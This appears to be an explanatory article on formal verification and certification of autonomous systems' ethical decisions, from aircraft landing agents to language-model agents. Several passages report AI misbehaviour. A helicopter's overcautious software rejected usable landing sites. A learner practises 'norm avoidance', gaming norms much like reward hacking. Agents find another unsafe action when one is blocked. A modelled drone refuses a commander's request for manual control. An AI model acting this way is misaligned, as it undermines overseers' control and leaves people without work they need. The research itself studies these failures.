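The last row may be the hardest. No rule requires pilots to notice that a wing has come off or that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, but engineers have to provide for both. Giving a program the same exam as human pilots would not work either, since it could store every answer without being able to apply any.

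The framework divides an autonomous system's behaviour into three layers. The reactions layer works like an autopilot, the rules layer follows regulations such as the Rules of the Air, and the principles layer handles situations that the rules do not cover or that may require breaking a rule. A proof that an agent follows the Rules of the Air therefore replaces roughly one of the pilot's exams. Fisher and colleagues call this kind of analysis "necessary, though not sufficient". It does not cover handling skill, the ability to recognise a worrying sound or vibration, or most of airmanship. They describe the verification of the Ethan aircraft agent as an initial attempt at the principles layer.

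That layer needs a legal basis as well as a proof. Fisher and colleagues want the certification process to establish which rules matter most and when a system may break one. They report that, at the time, German law did not let drivers exceed the speed limit even in a life-threatening emergency, because nobody should endanger one person to save another. Under that law, a proof that a car would speed only to save a life would also show that the car would break the law in such a case.

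### From a requirement to a safety case

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Engineers divide the main claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each. A formal proof can support some of these smaller claims.

Michael Fisher gave the magazine Flying an example that shows how this could work. A malfunctioning aircraft must land at once, and it can use a car park beside a school full of children, a field full of animals, or an empty road. Its ranking puts human life first, then animal life, then property, so it chooses the road. Engineers could write the requirement as three properties:

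```
1.  □(A land(car_park) → ¬B available(field) ∧ ¬B available(road))
2.  □(A land(field) → ¬B available(road))
3.  □(B emergency ∧ B some_site_available
        → ◇(A land(car_park) ∨ A land(field) ∨ A land(road)))
```

The first two express the ranking. An aircraft that circled until it ran out of fuel would satisfy both, so the third requires it to land somewhere. Fisher and colleagues similarly note that an automated air traffic controller could prevent every conflict by grounding all aircraft.

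Suppose that the environment model selects any combination of available sites at the start of a run and then keeps it fixed. With three sites there are eight combinations, including the one with no site at all. The rest of the evidence might look like this:

| Step | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The regulator accepts the ranking | The ranking ignores the aircraft's own passengers |
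| Formal property | The three formulas, each with an explanation in English | "Eventually" sets no deadline for landing |
| Model | The agent's program, run with all eight combinations | A school bus turns onto the road after the aircraft has chosen it |
| Tool result | AJPF finds no errors, but does find the fault in a copy with the ranking reversed | AJPF itself has a bug |
| Match with the running code | Records show that the installed program is the one AJPF checked | The flight computer executes the program differently |
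| Simulation | The aircraft reaches the road from many heights and in many winds | The real aircraft turns more slowly than the simulated one |
| Field tests | The sensors recognise real roads, fields and car parks | The tests miss a rare condition, such as low sun on a wet road |

AJPF makes the fifth step easier because it checks the agent's own program. The later steps can still undermine the earlier ones. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a spacecraft that grasps orbital debris with a robotic arm. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for the system and checked them both by formal verification and with monitors while it ran. Some requirements that appeared to hold in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical hardware.

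Another project in that workshop report concerns drones that inspect underground mines, where GPS does not work. Its safety argument concentrates on the drone's ability to retrace its path and land safely after a failure such as a lost signal. The engineers analysed hazards including collision, fire and explosion, then combined laboratory experiments with a simulated mine. A narrow claim like this is easier to support than a claim that the drone always makes good decisions.

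### How aviation standards credit a proof

DO-178C is the main standard for assuring the software on civil aircraft. Its supplement DO-333 lets engineers use formal methods to produce some of the evidence that would otherwise come from reviews and tests. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), DO-333 emphasises sound methods, which never report that a property holds when the program can violate it.

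NASA's *DO 333 case studies* apply three kinds of formal method to a flight guidance system: theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation, which analyses a simplified version of everything a program might compute. They show how each can produce evidence for DO-178C's verification objectives, but they are not a complete certification effort. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) cites successful work at Dassault-Aviation and Airbus in which formal methods replaced some testing.

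A proof about conventional flight software can therefore count towards certification. Engineers can often specify such software exactly, for instance by stating what a function must return for each input. For the landing agent, DO-333 provides a way to show that it follows its ranking, but somebody still has to justify the ranking. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* lists the validity of requirements among the long-standing problems in certification, even for ordinary software.

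The tools also need scrutiny. DO-178C distinguishes development tools, such as compilers, from verification tools, as *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains. A faulty development tool can put an error into the aircraft's software, while a faulty verification tool can only fail to detect one. AJPF is a verification tool, so it could not make the landing agent choose the car park, but it could wrongly report that the agent never does so when the road is available.

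NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* states that engineers generally have to qualify any tool they use to create DO-333 evidence, which means showing that the tool is dependable. Another document, DO-330, explains how. Engineers had rarely qualified formal methods tools, so NASA, encouraged by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), commissioned trial qualifications between 2014 and 2016. One of the tools was Java PathFinder, the model checker on which AJPF is based. NASA's *DO 330 case studies RC* cover another model checker, Kind 2.

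These were simulated qualifications, intended to help certifiers and applicants with real ones. Even a real qualification of Java PathFinder would not cover AJPF's extra operators for beliefs and goals. The Gwendolen interpreter would run on the aircraft whenever the agent made a decision, so engineers would presumably also have to assure it, and the Java virtual machine beneath it, as flight software.

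### Seventy-nine helicopter landings

Costello and his co-authors examined how far flight tests alone could support certification. Their data came from a UH-1 helicopter with decision software built by Aurora Flight Sciences for the US Office of Naval Research. The software scanned unprepared ground with a laser sensor and chose a place to land, with a test pilot on board ready to take over.

In six flights in Virginia between December 2017 and January 2018, the helicopter made 33 autonomous landings under controlled conditions, with no safety problems. When testers drove a golf cart into the landing zone during an approach, the helicopter broke off the landing and flew away along an escape route. In the spring of 2018, it made another 46 landings during 15 flights at a Marine Corps base in the California desert. In one of them, its downwash raised so much dust that the pilot considered it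 a full "brownout", but it still landed.

But the software was too cautious for the desert. It treated an object 11 inches high as an obstacle, so it rejected landing spots because of small shrubs and tumbleweeds that a pilot would have ignored. At one site, Marines had laid out sandbags to show pilots where to land. The software classified the sandbags as an obstruction and chose another spot, and the pilot took over.

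Costello and colleagues concluded that none of the system's decisions would have been unsafe, but they judged it unsuitable for the mission and said the Navy would not certify it. Senior officers who approve human helicopter commanders saw the results and agreed unanimously that the system could not yet make decisions reserved for qualified pilots. The exercise is useful evidence of what experienced certifiers look for, although it was retrospective, the same pilot flew every test, and the system was a technology demonstrator never intended for operational use.

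A proof of safe behaviour would probably not have changed the verdict. Even if a model checker had shown that the software never lands where it believes there is an obstacle, the software could still have refused a usable site, so the proof would have been consistent with everything that went wrong in the desert.

Such caution could be dangerous in an emergency, even though all three formulas would still hold. If scrub beside the empty road led the landing agent to believe the road was unavailable, it would choose the field full of animals. If it also rejected the field, it would choose the car park beside the school.

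### Leaving the certified limits

Costello and colleagues suggest certifying an autonomous system according to what it will not do. The helicopter could choose freely within limits on conditions such as the wind and the size and slope of the landing zone. If it reached a limit, it would revert to behaviour that certifiers already understood.

The limits may become outdated as parts wear out or surroundings change. Fisher, Collins and colleagues therefore propose that a system should check whether it remains within the bounds under which the regulator approved it. They call this self-certification, although the system cannot issue or renew its own certificate. It needs two descriptions to make the check:

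- The self model describes the system's components and how each should behave.
- The safety model records the assumptions and limits from the certification process, including the safety case.

For example, the self model might specify that a sensor reports 20 times a second. If the rate drops to 10, the agent can infer a malfunction and then tell the operator, change the mission or rely on other sensors. A sensor that reports on time but sends wrong data is harder to detect, because the self model must also describe what plausible data look like.

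The proposal covers how to detect that a system has left its certified bounds and how to keep the problem from getting worse, but not how to return to those bounds. This is a serious limitation for emergency landings, because an aircraft with a failed engine has left normal operation and still has to land somewhere. For the certificate to cover its choice of landing site, the regulator has to approve bounds that include the engine failure and other faults likely to accompany it, such as a loss of electrical power to the sensors.

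### Who has the final say?

Webster and colleagues assumed that a remote pilot could take control of their aircraft at any time. *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* instead models two teams of people and drones in which a human commander's request for manual control is refused while the drone is avoiding an intruder or its battery is too low. This may be justified, since the study notes that commanders may be tired, distracted or slow to react. But a safety case that relied on human override would fail for this drone in the situations where a certifier might most want a person to intervene.

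The study uses MCMAS, a model checker for systems with several agents, and presents its method as a step towards certification evidence. The model has 11 agents, including drones, commanders, route planners and a shared environment. In an ethical dilemma, each action has one consequence, and engineers assign that consequence a utility based on safety regulations or codes of conduct. The method then applies either the utilitarian principle or a do-no-harm principle, which permits only actions with no negative consequences.

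The utilitarian and do-no-harm principles can conflict when a drone with a low battery must land and there is no empty field in sight. If every landing does some harm, the utilitarian principle permits the least harmful one, but the do-no-harm principle permits none. A certifier would need to know what the drone does when it has no permitted action, because the battery will run out anyway.

Engineers can use MCMAS to get a counterexample or step through a decision, and both could help a certifier understand why the model permits an action. But the engineers write the model separately from the drone's software, so a safety case would also need evidence that the two match.

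For robots in nuclear facilities, Luckcuck and colleagues propose that an inspector should be able to question the machine. The inspector might ask why the robot cannot go to a waypoint too close to a drum of radioactive waste. The robot would evaluate the instruction without carrying it out, then explain which restriction forbids it. Unlike model checking, such questions cannot cover every case, but they let an inspector explore situations the engineers did not anticipate.

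Luckcuck and his co-authors had not yet implemented the design when they described it in 2022. It builds on principles that representatives of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation helped write, under which autonomous components should be "as transparent and verifiable as possible". The regulator's participation shows interest in verifiable decisions, but it is not approval of a particular robot.

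### What regulators have required and accepted

Regulators have usually dealt with autonomy by keeping a person responsible. In 2014, Webster and colleagues cited guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization that an unmanned aircraft flying near other civil aircraft must have a remote pilot. Fisher and colleagues reported in 2020 that the FAA certified the human operators of commercial drones under 25 kg. The FAA allowed the test helicopter to fly under an experimental certificate, but only with a qualified pilot on board.

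According to Fisher and colleagues, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic required that a person always be able to control the vehicle, although politicians were discussing how to change this. US federal policy included testing, validation and verification in a 15-point safety assessment for highly automated vehicles. These accounts describe the rules of 2014 to 2020, which may have changed since.

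The British standard BS 8611 helps designers identify and reduce ethical hazards in robots, but Fisher and colleagues point out that general recommendations, such as making decisions transparent, are too vague to certify a system against. According to *Flying*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expected AI in commercial air transport as soon as 2035 and said that aviation would need ethical guidelines first.

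The air-taxi company Wisk Aero told the magazine that it uses the FAA's pilot training standards as a guide, so that its software covers everything a pilot does. The company still plans to have a person on the ground monitoring each flight.

None of these works reports an aviation or road regulator accepting a proof of ethical decision-making. Webster and colleagues describe evidence that a manufacturer could submit, NASA's tool qualifications were simulated, and the MCMAS study presents its method as a step towards certification. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, dated June 2026, still describes the assurance of autonomous systems as "unresolved".

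## Can these methods be applied to learned controllers and language-model agents?

The decision programs in the earlier sections had plans, rankings or rules that a person could read, but many newer systems do not. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually changes its behaviour to increase them. The result is a policy, which gives an action for every situation and is usually a neural network. A language-model agent is a large language model that chooses actions and their order, such as searching a database and then sending an email.

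AJPF could check the toy patrol robot completely because the robot had only four possible inputs. A language-model agent reads text, and 50-word messages from a vocabulary of 10,000 words already allow 10²⁰⁰ inputs. The robot's decision to stop was also a single line of code, so anyone could see what deleting it would do. A network's decision comes from all its numbers together (about eight billion in a small language model), and none of them is labelled as a rule about obstacles. Finally, the formula □(B obstacle → ◇A stop) refers to a statement that the robot stores, "obstacle", but a network stores no such statement for obstacles or for harm.

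Alcaraz (2026) notes in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* that learning by trial and error gives no guarantee of what a system has learnt. Drechsler and Plump (2026) write in *Formal Raising* that verifying the internals of arbitrary language models is unrealistic with current techniques. Researchers therefore mostly check something outside the network, such as the actions it proposes, the workflow it runs in or the decisions it has already made.

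### Supervising a learned policy

A shield sits between a learned policy and the world and removes any action that could break a safety rule. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) uses one in a simulated robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People may be standing on the bridge, and some fall into the river, where they drown unless the robot rescues them.

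Suppose the robot is about to cross and a person is one step ahead. Its policy estimates a reward of 9 for moving forward, 7 for waiting and 5 for turning back. Without a shield, the robot moves forward and may knock the person into the water. The shield removes "forward", so the robot waits.

A shield can stop the robot from pushing someone but cannot make it carry out a rescue, which takes many steps in the right order. Dargasz therefore adds a separate network trained for rescues and a reasoning unit that determines which duties apply. Under the unit's two rules, a person on the bridge is a reason not to push them off, and a person in the water is a reason to rescue them.

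| Person on the bridge | Person in the water | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Deliver the package |
| Yes | No | Deliver the package, without any move that could push the person off |
| No | Yes | Carry out the rescue |
| Yes | Yes | Rescue without pushing if possible, and otherwise follow the higher-priority rule |

The robot learns these rules from feedback. If it ignores a drowning person, a "moral judge" tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds the missing rule. People can read the rules it has learnt, which they could not do with a network trained on rewards alone. In the prototype, however, the judge is a rule-based program, so the experiments don't show whether real people would give consistent feedback.

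The shield guarantees that the robot never takes a step that the shield's model links to a collision, however poor the policy is. This guarantee depends on the model being right and the robot detecting the person. The rescue duty has no comparable guarantee, because a trained network carries it out.

The rules can also be wrong. Dargasz considers a robot that prioritizes rescue and pushes someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person, which she calls arguably justifiable. But nobody in her scenario can get out of the water unaided, so the robot would then have two people to rescue. The rules depend on the facts of the moment and don't account for the consequences of breaking one of them, which Dargasz discusses as a problem for the approach.

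A normative supervisor works like a shield but derives its prohibitions from a body of norms. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) tests one on a small version of Pac-Man with one ghost on a five-by-three grid. Eating the ghost after a power pellet earns 200 points, so training for points favors eating it. The norms require Pac-Man to be benevolent, and eating a person counts as not being benevolent. If the norms also count the ghost as a person, the supervisor can derive that Pac-Man must not eat it.

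The norms alone define "benevolent" here, so a Pac-Man that trapped the ghost in a corner for the whole game would comply. The grid is small enough to make an exhaustive check conceivable, since there are at most 15 × 15 × 2 = 450 combinations of Pac-Man's position, the ghost's position and whether the pellet is present.

For a larger version of the game, researchers usually rely on test runs. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes a learner trained on 250 games and a supervisor evaluated on 1,000, all starting from the same position. Even 1,000 games without a violation would show with 95% confidence only that violations occur in fewer than about 0.3% of games from that position.

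Alcaraz's design gives the learner several advisers, which represent different stakeholders and argue about whether a norm applies in the current situation. He also studies what he calls norm avoidance, in which the learner games the norms instead of respecting their purpose, much as learners exploit badly designed rewards. A supervisor that checks only whether the agent has broken a norm would not detect this. He proposes a way to reduce the problem but leaves formal guarantees to future work.

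Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, come closer to verifying a learned policy. They approximate a neural policy with a finite model, use model checking to determine whether the agent has the right obligations, and modify a policy that does not meet them. The check is exhaustive for the finite model, so how much it shows about the original network depends on how closely the two agree. Their examples include toy grid worlds.

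### Testing a language model's driving decisions

The driving system in *SanDRA* uses a language model to suggest driving actions and tests each suggestion before the car acts. Software describes the traffic in words, including each nearby vehicle's speed and distance. The model then ranks three of 12 possible pairs of actions. Each pair combines one of four speed choices with one of three lane choices, such as "decelerate" and "follow lane".

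The software translates each pair into temporal logic. "Accelerate" means acceleration always exceeds a small threshold, and "left lane" means the car eventually reaches the left lane and stays there. The software can also add three formalised German traffic rules, on safe distance, abrupt braking and speed limits.

Reachability analysis then calculates the set of positions and speeds the car could have at each moment while satisfying the formulas and avoiding other vehicles. If the set becomes empty before the planning period ends, the software rejects the pair and tries the next. If all three fail, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre.

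In one example, a car approached a junction at 7.7 m/s after its user had asked it to "drive faster". GPT-4o suggested three options, in this order: accelerating into the right lane, moving into that lane at a steady speed, and slowing down in the current lane. The first left the car with nowhere to go after 2.4 seconds, and the second also led to a collision. The third avoided a collision but was illegal, because the car was going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly, which the rules forbid without a reason. The car therefore used the fail-safe manoeuvre and stopped. The formalisation resolves this conflict by defining abrupt braking as justified whenever the fail-safe manoeuvre requires it.

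The researchers compared their system with DiLu, another driving system based on a language model, in a motorway simulation. The table shows results for dense traffic on four lanes, with 30 runs of 30 steps for each version. "Most likely" means the software predicts one path for each vehicle, and "all possible" means it allows for everything each vehicle might do within the model.

| System | Runs without a collision | Steps without a collision or violation | Distance travelled | Steps using the fail-safe |
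|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 8.0 | 94.8 m | – |
| Most likely paths, no traffic rules | 73.3% | 10.9 | 93.7 m | 6.8% |
| Most likely paths, with rules | 96.7% | 19.9 | 68.4 m | 25.0% |
| All possible paths, no rules | 100% | 14.1 | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| All possible paths, with rules | 100% | 20.9 | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

Checking the rules reduced the number of steps with a problem by more than 40%, but even the best version broke a rule on about nine out of 30 steps. It also braked so often that it covered about a quarter less distance than DiLu. The researchers attribute much of the braking to runs that began with the car too close to the vehicle ahead.

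Thirty collision-free runs are weak statistical evidence. Even if they were independent, they would rule out only a collision rate above about 10%, and they used just ten starting situations. The case for safety therefore depends on the mathematics, but calculating the exact set of reachable states is generally infeasible, so the software calculates a slightly larger one. If this larger set is empty, the action is certainly unsafe, but a non-empty set does not guarantee that a safe path exists. The fail-safe manoeuvre, which the software prepares in parallel, provides a firmer guarantee, but only if other drivers behave as the model assumes.

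The language model contributes little to safety. Each check took about 0.03 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to reply, so testing all 12 pairs without a language model was faster than waiting for the reply. Including the traffic rules in the model's instructions only slightly changed how often its first suggestion was safe. The model is mainly useful for choosing among safe actions, for example based on what the passenger has asked for.

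### Proof, statistics and blocking for software agents

An agent that does office work, unlike one that drives a car, has no equations of motion to check, but engineers can still make precise claims about it. One such claim is that an agent sends each email it drafts only after a person has reviewed it.

| Kind of assurance | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive proof | No path through the workflow reaches "send" without passing "human review" | Whether the reviewer reads the email carefully |
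| Statistical assurance | With 95% confidence, the agent sends an unreviewed email in at most 1% of tasks like those tested | Unusual tasks, and the remaining 1% |
| Blocking at run time | Software refuses every "send" command that has no recorded review | Whether the agent completes the task, and what else it does |

The statistical claim would require 299 randomly chosen tests without a single failure. Stricter limits need proportionally more tests.

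*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) provides the first kind of assurance. Many agents run inside a workflow, a graph whose nodes are steps such as calling a language model, using a tool or getting a person's approval. Agentproof extracts this graph automatically from four popular programming frameworks. To check that a person approves every email, it deletes the approval nodes and looks for a remaining path from the start to "send". If a developer has added a shortcut that lets urgent messages skip approval, Agentproof finds that path and prints it.

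Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves. It found structural faults in five, including an email workflow in which ordinary messages stopped at the drafting step. Ten included no human approval, although some of those tasks may not have needed it. Because the researchers planted the faults, these figures show that the tool can detect them, not how common they are. The structural checks took about 0.1 seconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes.

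The proof covers every path in the graph, including untested ones, but not the content that the language model produces at each step. It can therefore establish that a person sees every email but not that the emails are honest. It also requires a graph fixed in advance. But most deployed agents make up their plans as they go, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies.

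For language-model agents, engineers mostly rely on checks at run time. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which checks the model's next command against rules about the order of actions while the model is still generating it. Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance with those rules from 83.7% to 100%. Another system, ProbGuard, learns from past runs how likely each situation is to lead to a violation and warns in advance. It reduced unsafe behaviour by about 65% in simulated household agents, but it does not guarantee safety.

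Blocking individual unsafe actions doesn't necessarily make the whole task safe. In a study of agents that handle transactions, software blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the software blocked one unsafe action, the agents often found another. Dantas and colleagues call this effect the "verifier tax", although the finding rests on one study. Agent-C avoided it in its own tests by making the model generate a permitted command instead of only refusing the forbidden one, and GPT-5 completed slightly more tasks with Agent-C than without it.

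### Putting ethical properties into training

Drechsler and Plump propose using formal properties while a model is still learning. They build on "model raising", the idea that a language model should acquire values along with its other abilities instead of afterwards. In Formal Raising, people write selected values as properties that a program can check, and the results of these checks help shape the training.

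Each property has a priority, such as 100 for protecting life, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy. If an attacker asks where someone is, telling the truth endangers a life and lying violates truthfulness, so the program ranks lying above telling the truth. It compares actions the same way the Ethan aircraft agent does, so it needs no separate rule allowing lies in an emergency. If two actions tie at every priority level, the program reports that its rules don't determine a choice.

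Designers can also mark a property as "hard", which places it above all ordinary properties. The example program marks non-discrimination as hard, but not protecting life. If one action discriminates and the other endangers a life, the program picks the action that endangers a life, even though protecting life has the highest number in the table. Drechsler and Plump illustrate the hard rule only with a choice between discrimination and a minor inconvenience, where the result looks sensible.

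Drechsler and Plump suggest several ways to use these verdicts. A developer could turn them into examples of good and bad behaviour, remove bad actions before the model carries them out, or send ties to a human teacher. The paper contains no training experiment. The verdicts are exact, but only for a description that already states whether an action is, for example, manipulative. A model trained on the verdicts would also learn only a tendency to agree with them, so Drechsler and Plump want some properties to remain as checks when the model acts.

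*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) bases the reward on how well a car satisfies three formal German motorway rules. A network learns to predict future violations, and an ordinary planner, which can look only about two seconds ahead, uses these predictions to choose a path. If the car is overtaking a long truck as it approaches a no-overtaking sign, the network should warn the planner while there is still time to return to the right lane.

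Huang and colleagues report that this prevented violations on recordings of German motorways. The prediction is limited because the network receives information about signs only within 100 metres. At 30 m/s, the car covers that distance in 3.3 seconds, which may not be enough time to finish passing a truck. The rules are formal, but the predictions are learned estimates, so there is no proof that the car will comply.

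### Checking decisions already made

Formal rules can also be used to audit a system whose workings are secret. *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (T.V. and Rao, 2025) does this for COMPAS, which American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. T.V. and Rao wrote five properties in a logic that combines time with obligation and permission, then used the Z3 solver to check them against a dataset of past scores. COMPAS failed three, and they concluded that it could not count as ethical.

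The failures are poor evidence of discrimination because the formulas differ in meaning from their English versions. The table lists the three failed properties. Its last column follows from the standard rules of the logic and from how T.V. and Rao matched the logic's terms to the dataset.

| Property in English | Formula, simplified | What the formula requires |
|---|---|---|
| The system must assess people without using sensitive attributes | Obligatory: not African-American → assessed | Everyone who is not African-American has the value "reoffended" |
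| It must not label people as reoffenders because of sensitive attributes | Forbidden: African-American → labelled | Everyone is African-American and has a low score |
| It must not label people who have no prior offences | Forbidden: no prior offences → labelled | Everyone has no prior offences and a low score |

The first row is wrong because T.V. and Rao represent "assessed" with a column that, in the best-known version of the data, records whether the person later reoffended. The other two are wrong because forbidding a whole "if … then" statement requires its first part to be true and its second part false for everyone. Even a perfectly fair system would fail all three on any realistic dataset.

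Some of the successful checks are just as uninformative. COMPAS satisfied a property about the right to appeal, but the check treats a "High" risk label as permission to appeal. A loan system in the same study satisfied a property requiring it to approve or not approve every application, which a system that never replied would also satisfy.

COMPAS may still be unfair, but showing this would require comparing similar people of different races, which none of these formulas does. T.V. and Rao present their results as an illustration of the method, not as a finding about the deployed systems. They also point out that they checked recorded decisions, not the model that produced them. Even with correct formulas, such an audit would cover everyone in the dataset but prove nothing about defendants outside it.

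### If AI writes the proofs, who checks the rules?

Language models make similar mistakes when they translate requirements into logic. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o described planning problems in PDDL, a formal language for stating a starting situation and a goal. Its output was grammatically valid in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2%. Current models probably do better than these older ones, but the main danger is still a valid formula with the wrong meaning, because a model checker will accept it. As with the translations of traffic law, the checker can then pass an unsafe system.

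People make these errors too. One of the example policies in *Agentproof* is named "deploy approval" and states that if the agent deploys software, approval must follow. The name suggests that approval should come first. Drechsler and Plump give a better pattern, in which the system records authorisation as a fact and may carry out a dangerous action only while that fact is true. In temporal logic, the two versions give opposite results:

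| What the agent does | □(deploy → ◇approve) | □(deploy → approved) |
|---|---|---|
| Gets approval once, then deploys | Fails | Holds |
| Deploys, then gets approval | Holds | Fails |

Finding the proof is becoming the easier part, since AI systems can now write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Dantas and colleagues describe DafnyPro, which uses a language model to help prove that programs meet their specifications and succeeded on 86% of a standard set of problems. People don't have to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because a separate program checks every step, but that program does not check whether the theorem is the one people wanted.

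This leaves specification as a larger share of the work, but making proofs easier to produce will help less with ethical choice than with mathematics, because most of the proofs about aircraft, cars and robots came from model checkers, which already work automatically. AI could help most where the model checker's search becomes too large. AJPF took days to check the robot that ranked three tasks by Asimov's laws, and an AI system might instead prove the same properties for any number of tasks. Claims about cameras and other drivers would still need real-world evidence.

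AI can also help with the specification. Drechsler and Plump suggest that a language model could draft formal properties from policy documents, software could check them for contradictions and redundancy, and experts could approve the result. Those checks would miss the deployment error, because a rule that puts approval last is consistent. Some translation tools ask the user a question when a requirement is ambiguous. A similar tool could show the expert the two runs in the table above and ask which should be allowed. An expert who cannot read temporal logic could answer, and the answer would show which formula is wrong.
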